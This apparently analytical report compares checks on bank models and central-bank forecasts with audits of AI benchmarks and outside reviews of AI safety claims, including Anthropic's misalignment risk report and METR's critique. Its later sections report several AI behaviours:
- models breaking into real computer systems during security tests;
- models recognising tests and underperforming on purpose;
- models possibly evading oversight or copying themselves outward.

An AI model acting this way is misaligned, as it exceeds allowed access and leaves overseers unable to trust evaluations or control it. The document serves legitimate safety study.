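The guiding idea was *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. The regulators said that it depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator who fears for a bonus may keep quiet, one who doesn't understand the model can't find the flaw, and one without influence will be ignored. The letter also warns, in line with the VaR record, that validation is especially important in good times, when estimates of risk can become too optimistic and recent data contain no examples of stress.

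The guidance is popular with people who write about model risk. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, recommend that engineers use similar methods. They write that American and British rules have caused "a deep and lasting change in bank modelling culture". They may be right, but they don't measure the change. Banks' VaR exceptions have been close to the target rate in recent years, but the capital rules and the banks' own methods also changed, so nobody can say how much SR 11-7 contributed.

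JPMorgan is a clear counterexample. In January 2012, nine months after the guidance appeared, its model-review group approved the faulty VaR model behind the Chief Investment Office's losses. The bank's investigation later found that the group had asked for only limited backtesting. The group was formally independent, but the unit that wanted a lower VaR estimate was pressing for quick approval.

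### What replaced SR 11-7 in 2026

SR 11-7 is no longer in force. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with shorter and looser guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the central ideas, including effective challenge, and describes model inventories as common practice in the industry. But four changes reduce the pressure on banks:

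- Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.
- The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.
- The fixed yearly review has gone, and how often a bank validates a model depends on the model and its use.
- The quality of validation now depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure", where the 2011 letter put more stress on who carries it out.

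The last change has some merit, since JPMorgan's separate review group didn't stop a bad model. But a supervisor can check an organisation chart more easily than the rigour of a review, so the new wording may be harder to apply. Dropping the yearly review saves work on models that hardly change.

The definition of a model is also narrower. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and programs that follow fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so many of the expert systems of the 1980s would not count. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because they are changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced a forthcoming request for information on how banks use them.

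In November the OCC partly filled this gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. Following an executive order, the US government now uses the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests basing controls on what could go wrong rather than on how sophisticated the system is. In its example, a simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. Examiners can look for independent validation and challenge, as they did under SR 11-7. However, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for the banks themselves.

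One reason for separate treatment is that yearly validation suits a model that stays the same between reviews. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that a system that keeps retraining breaks this assumption, because the version in use may no longer be the one somebody validated. Banks can also share a risk even if each one checks its own system well. Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that when many AI agents run on the same underlying model, adding more agents doesn't reduce the risk they share. Their numbers are illustrative, but the logic is the same as for climate models with a common error.

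The weaker guidance might eventually produce better evidence than the stronger guidance did. If banks just below the $30 billion threshold cut back on validation and similar banks just above it don't, researchers could compare how their models perform. This comparison would still require banks to disclose far more about their models than they do now.

### The Bank of England's forecast errors

The Bank of England publishes forecasts four times a year, and outsiders can compare them with official statistics. In late 2022 inflation reached 11.1%, more than 8 percentage points above what the Bank had forecast in mid-2021. The Bank's governing body then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting.

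Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, compared the Bank's forecasts with those of private forecasters and six other central banks. Their accuracy had worsened about as much as the Bank's, so he attributed most of the decline to the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and disrupted supply chains. The more serious problem was the state of the Bank's software and models. Some important software was out of date, the main economic model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings, and years of makeshift fixes had made the system so unwieldy that staff struggled to learn from their own errors.

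Bernanke was also wary of how forecasters worked around these faults. They started each new forecast from the last one, made small changes, and used judgement to "paper over problems with the models". Adjusting forecasts by hand may help people stay with a useful model after it errs, but here it also hid the need for repairs. Bernanke wanted staff to report large errors and trace their causes. He also wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios and put less emphasis on a single central forecast. City AM's *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform* reported that the review also proposed scrapping the Bank's fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as widening bands.

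Official reviews had examined the Bank's forecasting in 2012 and 2015, the second by the Bank's own Independent Evaluation Office, but the neglect still happened. Making errors visible did not by itself give anyone the time or budget to fix their causes.

The Bank committed to all 12 recommendations. Its published forecast, which used to represent the policy committee's "best collective judgement", has since become a baseline that a majority considers reasonable, presented with more scenarios and analysis of risks. Staff have also improved how COMPASS handles energy prices, updated their estimate of how fast interest rates affect the economy, and begun checking the economy's productive capacity more often. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) is meant to be the first of a series. The Bank released the code and data with it, and *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry,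 Hurley and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, so outsiders can redo the calculations.

That evaluation compares the Bank's typical error from 2015 to 2025 with that of simple alternatives, using only the data available at the time of each forecast. The table shows each alternative's error divided by the Bank's, so a number above 1 means the Bank was more accurate.

| Variable and alternative | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
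|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation, COMPASS without judgement | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inflation, outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GDP growth, autoregression | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth, autoregression | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment, autoregression | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The Bank's large lead in the current quarter comes mostly from monthly figures and business surveys, which its staff use and the autoregression ignores. Beyond a year, the Bank forecast inflation and growth about as well as the autoregression, a formula with no economics in it. Its typical error for current-quarter unemployment was more than three times the autoregression's. The Bank attributes part of this to repeated changes to the end date of the government's pandemic job-support scheme, but concedes that the errors were fairly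 large at other times too. So its summary claim that no alternative would have outperformed it over the decade is too generous on unemployment. The comparison with COMPASS is biased against the Bank's forecasts, because staff tested a version of the model that they had improved after seeing many of the outcomes.

A separate evaluation, *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), also found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks. However, the typical error one year ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. The Bank estimates that energy prices explain about half of the error at inflation's peak, but it accepts that its forecasts for the following years were repeatedly too low for reasons it understands less well.

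It is too soon to know whether the reforms have improved the forecasts. The evaluation covers forecasts through August 2025, most of which were made before the reforms.

### Checks that failed to prevent overtrust

Recording a model's errors, as in these cases, does not always lead people to trust it about as much as they should. Banks are the main counterexample. Supervisors had counted VaR exceptions since 1996, and the OCC had issued guidance on validating models in May 2000. Both were in place throughout the years when banks came to rely on models that failed in 2007.

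The checks were real, but they mostly tested the models in calm conditions. Good results in those years may even have done harm by giving people a reason to trust the models in conditions where nobody had tested them. A weather model is tested on storms, droughts and heatwaves somewhere in the world every week, so its record covers far more of the conditions in which people will use it.

Another weakness is that most checkers depend on the people they check. A bank pays its own validators. The Bank of England's staff evaluate forecasts that their colleagues made and their policy committee approved. Weather services also score their own forecasts, but the observations are public and rival centres can recalculate the scores. Publishing code and data, as the Bank of England has now done, offers some of the same protection. A commercial bank's internal validation reports are confidential, so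 outsiders usually don't learn that a validator gave in to pressure until after a large loss.

Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because institutions reform after their worst years, and an ordinary year usually follows an exceptionally bad one with or without reform. Suppose that each year a forecaster has an 80% chance of a 1-point error and a 20% chance of a 6-point error, for an average of 2 points. If the forecaster's employer orders a reform after every 6-point year, the error in the following year will average 2 points, two-thirds lower, even if the reforms are useless. Similarly, inflation forecasts were bound to look better once the energy shock had passed.

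A comparison with similar institutions would help with this. Bernanke's comparison of the Bank with other central banks is a good example, but it was made before any reform, to explain the causes of the errors. Someone could repeat it in a few years to see whether the Bank has improved relative to the others.

### Better models or steadier trust

| Practice | What it makes visible | Who runs it | After a failure | Evidence of better models | Evidence of steadier trust |
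|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather verification | Errors of every forecast, against simple baselines | Forecasting centres, under common rules | Centres test a new version beside the old one | Strong | Suggestive: no lasting collapse, but no earlier surveys |
| Climate model intercomparison | Differences between models given the same inputs | Modelling groups, with open archives | Scientists study the model and may give it less weight | Moderate: later models did better, causes unclear | Little, and only among specialists |
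| 2010 review of the IPCC | Faults in how authors handle evidence and reviews | An outside committee of scientists | New rules on reviews, errors and conflicts of interest | Not applicable | None: trust recovered before it appeared |
| SR 11-7 and its successor | A bank's models and their flaws, mostly to the bank and its supervisors | The bank's own validators | Repair, limits on use, or approval under pressure | Weak: no comparison group | None |
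| Bank of England evaluations | Forecast errors and their likely causes | Bank staff, with occasional outside reviews | Model repairs and more use of scenarios | Too early to say | None |

Of the practices in the table, only weather verification has strong evidence that it improved the models, and none has been shown to stabilize trust. The evidence on trust is missing partly because trust is harder to measure than accuracy. Forecasters can score forecasts against outcomes they observe anyway, but finding out what users believe requires paying for a survey and repeating it for years.

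The available figures give no sign that performing well relative to peers protects an institution. In the Bank of England's own survey of public attitudes, the share of people satisfied with how it was controlling inflation, minus the share dissatisfied, fell to −21 points in August 2023, the lowest since the survey began in 1999. The Bank had forecast about as well as its peers, but households were comparing prices with what they used to pay, not comparing the Bank's forecasts with a statistical benchmark. The survey question was also about the Bank's policy rather than its forecasts, and people had reason to be unhappy with inflation so far above the 2% target.

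## Audits of AI evaluations: what test scores have supported

AI developers mostly score their models on tests that somebody wrote for the purpose, whereas a weather service scores its forecasts against weather that anyone can observe. The trust an AI result justifies therefore depends on the test. Researchers who audited these tests found many too weak to support the claims people base on them. Yet in the same years, AI models improved faster than most forecasters expected.

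### From a set of tasks to a claim

An AI evaluation consists of tasks for a model and a rule for scoring the results. A *benchmark* is an evaluation that researchers run in the same form on many models to compare them. For example, GSM8K consists of grade-school math word problems, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the reference answer.

If a model scores 90% on a test, its developer may say that it is good at multi-step reasoning. Whether the score supports that claim depends on the test's *construct validity*, or how well it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that people can handle by hand, so a model could do well on it and still fail when the numbers are larger.

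Claims about danger need more assumptions. Suppose a model answers only 30% of questions about laboratory virology correctly, and its developer concludes that it couldn't help an untrained person make a virus. That conclusion holds only if the questions cover what that person would need to know and the testers got the best performance anyone could from the model, since better instructions or tools might raise the score. A high score can also mislead, because a model may beat experts on written questions and still be little use to someone with no laboratory experience.

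### What the auditors counted

Bean and colleagues checked how carefully benchmark makers had connected scores to claims. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, the latest from 2024, and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model and then 29 experts narrowed these to 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

About 78% of the articles defined what they were trying to measure, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without such tests or estimates, readers can easily mistake luck for progress. If two models each answer 100 questions and score 80% and 76%, the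 margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so the 4-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better.

A benchmark may be valid even if its paper offers no evidence of validity, so these figures don't show what share of benchmarks are valid. The coding also involved judgement, and reviewers who independently coded the same 46 articles agreed only moderately.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission, reviews criticism of AI benchmarks in about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024. The researchers began with one critical paper, followed its references and the later work that cited it, and repeated this for each relevant article they found. They sorted the complaints into nine groups, ranging from poor records of how people made the test data to commercial pressure for high scores. Because they looked for criticism, their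 review shows what can go wrong with a benchmark but not how often it does.

The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Eriksson and colleagues cite evidence that scores on safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable in general, so a developer can present those gains in capability as progress on safety.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 AI safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They judged that 170 test only for known risks, for instance with a fixed list of prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Only 72 specify which risks they leave out. For 166, the main result is a simple pass rate, and just 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones.

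A pass rate can hide a lot. Many safety tests count how often a model refuses harmful requests, and they give equal weight to requests that people make every day and requests that hardly anyone makes. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

frequency of harmful answers = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 requests are of a common harmful kind and 1 is of a rare harmful kind. Two models with the same average score could then behave very differently.

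| | Refuses common kind | Refuses rare kind | Average refusal rate | Harmful answers per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 80% | 89.5% | 1.2 |
| Model B | 80% | 99% | 89.5% | 20 |

If an answer to the rare kind of request does 1,000 times as much harm as an answer to the common kind, model A causes almost seven times as much harm as model B, even though model A looks much safer. A regulator therefore can't use the average refusal rate to decide which of these models to worry about.

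### Leaked questions and recognised tests

Some tests lose their value after publication. Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which may include a public benchmark's questions and answers, a problem called *contamination*. If 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked, a model that gets 95% of those right and 50% of the others will score 59%, and users will overestimate its accuracy on new questions by 9 points. Bean and colleagues found that 38% of the benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which makes leaks more likely.

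Researchers have also found that models can often tell a test from ordinary use. This hardly matters for a mathematics exam, but it weakens tests of how a model tends to behave, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently otherwise. Tests for dangerous abilities have a related problem. Eriksson and colleagues cite work showing that developers can deliberately make a model underperform, which is known as *sandbagging*. This makes the model look less capable than it is, the opposite of contamination's usual effect.

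### Time horizons and saturation

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure in March 2025 that doesn't have a maximum score. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has AI models attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to each model's results:

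chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b × log₂(t ÷ h)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, b is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of four hours. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would.

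Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, when it was measured on a new and harder set of tasks.

METR needed the new tasks because the old ones had become saturated. In early 2026 it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. Replacing such tests is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than $1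 million.

The trend in AI time horizons is better established than their exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would make the horizons longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

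A bigger question is how well horizons predict performance in ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and, in most cases, automatic scoring. METR compares the people it times to new employees who don't know the project, and says models do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from a general capability index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to using such extrapolations to predict when AI will take over whole research projects, but a weaker one to METR's own measurements, since METR has never claimed that they apply to all work.

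METR's latest tests include some of this messier work. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

### Forecasts that were too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most groups had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. These results are evidence against across-the-board overtrust in AI, which should have led people to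 expect too much progress.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
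| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts were higher than most people's. Contaminated tests can't explain all of these results, because an open problem has no published solution for a model to memorise, and customers were paying for the products.

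Other evidence is less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath and the result was 40.7%, though they were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Cotra guessed in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March considered this much too conservative. METR measured 27 hours in November, close to Cotra's original guess, although it had changed the tasks. Most forecasters in Todd's comparison also correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now.

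A low forecast also doesn't prove that the forecaster trusted AI less than the evidence supported. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and that his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable at the time, though it became harder to defend as the faster trend continued through 2025. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so forecasters had less reason to expect it in other kinds of work.

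People can also trust one score too much as evidence of safety while underestimating the trend. Suppose a regulator considers a model dangerous once its horizon reaches 60 hours, and the best model today scores 20. If horizons doubled every seven months, roughly the pace before 2026, the regulator would have 11 months to prepare. If they doubled every 3.6 months, it would have less than six months. If the true horizon were also 2.3 times the measured one, it would have only about six weeks. The same problem affects safety claims that rely on what a model can't do. Limited capability was METR's main reason in October 2026 for agreeing that the risk from Anthropic's models was low.

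### A laboratory trial with novices

Researchers can test whether a model would help people do something dangerous by giving it to some people and not to others. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI models, and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 to attempt five laboratory tasks without human guidance. Three tasks were the core steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy.

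Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). Models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, so anyone predicting from those scores how much the models would help novices would probably have expected a larger effect. The models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

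The models may still have helped. Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 stages, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. Combining results across the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer who reported only "no significant difference" would be claiming more safety than the trial supports.

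Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with the models came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. This fits the earlier experiments, in which people who hadn't seen a model's results expected too much of it.

Hong and colleagues published the result in February 2026, six months after the trial's last session. At METR's current rate, time horizons would roughly triple in six months and grow almost twentyfold between the trial and December 2026. Models' ability to help in the laboratory may not improve as fast as their software skills, and we can't tell from METR's figures whether it does. But the trial is still weak evidence about today's models, just as the calm markets of 2005 were a poor guide to a bank's risks in 2007.

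### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different way to track AI progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. For each fragment of a text, the model gives a probability p to the fragment that actually comes next. Then:

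loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI measures its models' loss, where lower numbers mean better predictions, on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and says that models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76. Between those two losses, the typical probability a model gave to the correct fragment rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each limit only once they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

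This measure avoids some weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks. Private code is less likely to leak into training data, and models are still far from predicting it perfectly. But it has its own problem with construct validity, because after pretraining, developers improve models through *reinforcement learning*, which rewards them for good results. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied that loss doesn't register this. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists these figures from Kaplan's reply:

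| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest capability score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have done little to slow the progress that followed.

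Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model or format the test. For example, loss depends on how a model divides text into fragments. If a model divides a file into 1,000 fragments and has a total loss of 760, its loss per fragment is 0.76. If it divided the same file into 800 longer fragments and predicted the file equally well, its loss per fragment would be 0.95. If the limit applied to models with a loss below 0.80, this change would make the model appear to be well short of it without making it any less capable. Measuring loss per character would close this loophole, but developers could find others. Each developer also currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can't compare companies' figures directly.

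Kaplan warns that a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. His warning resembles Lucas's criticism of economic models, because the relationship between loss and capability might change once developers responded to the limit. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among downloadable reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (range 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and might slow it by less if they moved their effort into later stages of training.

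These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, which isn't quite what Pachocki proposed. Loss could still give earlier warning of rapid progress in pretraining than most benchmarks do. But it doesn't measure what a finished model can do or how safely it behaves, so meeting a limit on loss would be weak evidence of safety. The Rupture Brief adds that OpenAI's essays don't mention outside checks, whereas Kaplan suggests placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

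### Partial overtrust and no collapse

Overtrust, the first condition of a trust cycle, is present in only some uses of AI evaluations. Lawmakers and developers use benchmarks as evidence about risk even though little evidence supports many of them, and a careful reader could have seen this at the time. But the audits examined the tests, not how much people trusted them, so they can't show how common overtrust is. Forecasters made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress, although some had reasonable grounds for caution.

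The second condition, a visible failure, isn't clearly met. Evaluations have mostly failed because their questions leaked or became too easy. Specialists notice these failures, but none has been nearly as public as the failure of Google Flu Trends. There is also no sign of the third condition, overcorrection. When METR's old tasks stopped working, it replaced them, and even critics of the new figures kept debating what they meant.

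## Outside scrutiny of AI safety claims

In a 186-page report published in August 2026, Anthropic argued that its AI models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Two months later METR agreed with that conclusion but thought the argument for it was far too weak. By then Anthropic had cited the report as a reason not to pause its work.

### What a safety claim asserts

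A *safety claim* is a developer's statement that a system's risk is below some level, with supporting evidence. The evidence may appear in a *system card*, which is released with a model and describes its test results. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, for example, METR (2026) looked at scores on 212 benchmarks, questioned Anthropic and ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. A *risk report* argues that the overall risk from a company's models, including those that only its staff use, is at a particular level. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, a format borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

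Nobody can backtest a claim about catastrophes the way a bank backtests its VaR. If one expert puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 10%, a year without one is only 1.1 times as likely under the first estimate as under the second (0.99 ÷ 0.90). It would take about 24 such years to favour the first estimate by ten to one, and the AI models would have changed many times by then. Outsiders therefore have to judge the argument and any relevant smaller incidents.

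### Anthropic's argument

A model is *misaligned* if it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic's misalignment claim covers the models it had on 15 July 2026, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. The company considered eight ways such a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as holding back effort on safety research, hiding flaws in code, or copying itself to outside computers. In simplified form, its estimate multiplies three things:

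risk = chance of misalignment × harm if nothing stopped it × chance that safeguards fail

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate judgments for three kinds of misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known from the models' behaviour | Low expected harm | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
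| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Low expected harm | Likely |

Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities* (the ability to evade oversight without leaving signs). If they lack that ability, the absence of warning signs is good evidence that nothing is wrong.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and the company looks for signs of this and finds none. The chance falls to about 1% if the company's checks would catch 90% of such models, but only to about 7% if they would catch 30%. Finding nothing doesn't show how good the checks are, so the company needs independent evidence of that. Anthropic's list of limitations in its own argument includes the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and that they recognize tests more often than it believes.

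The company had also raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" in its previous report to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In those incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The outside partner that built the tests had told the models they had no internet access, but it had misconfigured the environment and they were in fact connected.

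Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how hard it was to count these cases. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth case there only while preparing material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which suggests that such break-ins were rare. But the fourth case dated from January, so a serious incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months at a company whose argument relies on noticing them.

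### METR's review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

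This review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic cut nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict on a different claim in May. Anthropic had argued in February that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR criticised part of the evidence, a survey of Anthropic's own staff, for its small sample and its framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed only because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the models couldn't do such work.

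### Why the grounds matter

How long an estimate of catastrophic risk stays low depends on why it is low. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model is capable of causing one and the developer's training and safeguards both fail to prevent it. The table multiplies the chance that the model is capable by the chance that the training and safeguards both fail.

| Chance that training and safeguards fail | Risk if there is a 2% chance the model is capable enough | Risk if there is a 50% chance |
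|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 10% |

Two developers, one with good safeguards and one with poor safeguards, can both truthfully report a risk below 1% while their models are weak. With stronger models, the developer with poor safeguards faces a risk of 10%, which it could not have predicted from its earlier record. Banks had the same problem with value-at-risk (VaR) models whose good results came from calm markets.

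Capabilities are also changing fast. At METR's current rate, models' time horizons would have grown about two and a half times between 15 July and early December, though their skill at sabotage may not have grown as quickly. A safety claim that depends on what models can't do therefore needs rechecking every few months, but one based on well-tested safeguards might last longer.

This casts doubt on Anthropic's use of the report in August. After OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* adds that Anthropic pointed to the risk report and considered a pause unnecessary as long as those measures held. METR accepted that the risk was low but thought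 the safeguards were not the main reason. Anthropic may still have been right not to pause in August, since weak models pose little risk, but their weakness is a poor reason to expect the risk to remain low.

Anthropic changed course somewhat. It had written to Congress that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later walked that letter back. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also reported that Anthropic had slowed some of its training.

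### Can outsiders check the checkers?

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR works from a research centre that also houses staff of AI companies, some of its people have close social ties to them, and Anthropic can withdraw any access it grants. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared evaluators placed inside AI companies with the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

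Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority to make Anthropic stop anything, and the 2011 guidance on bank models treated influence as a requirement for a useful challenge. The charge that METR is too friendly fits its published reviews less well. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence harshly in public, and it expected Anthropic to revise the February report after its comments.

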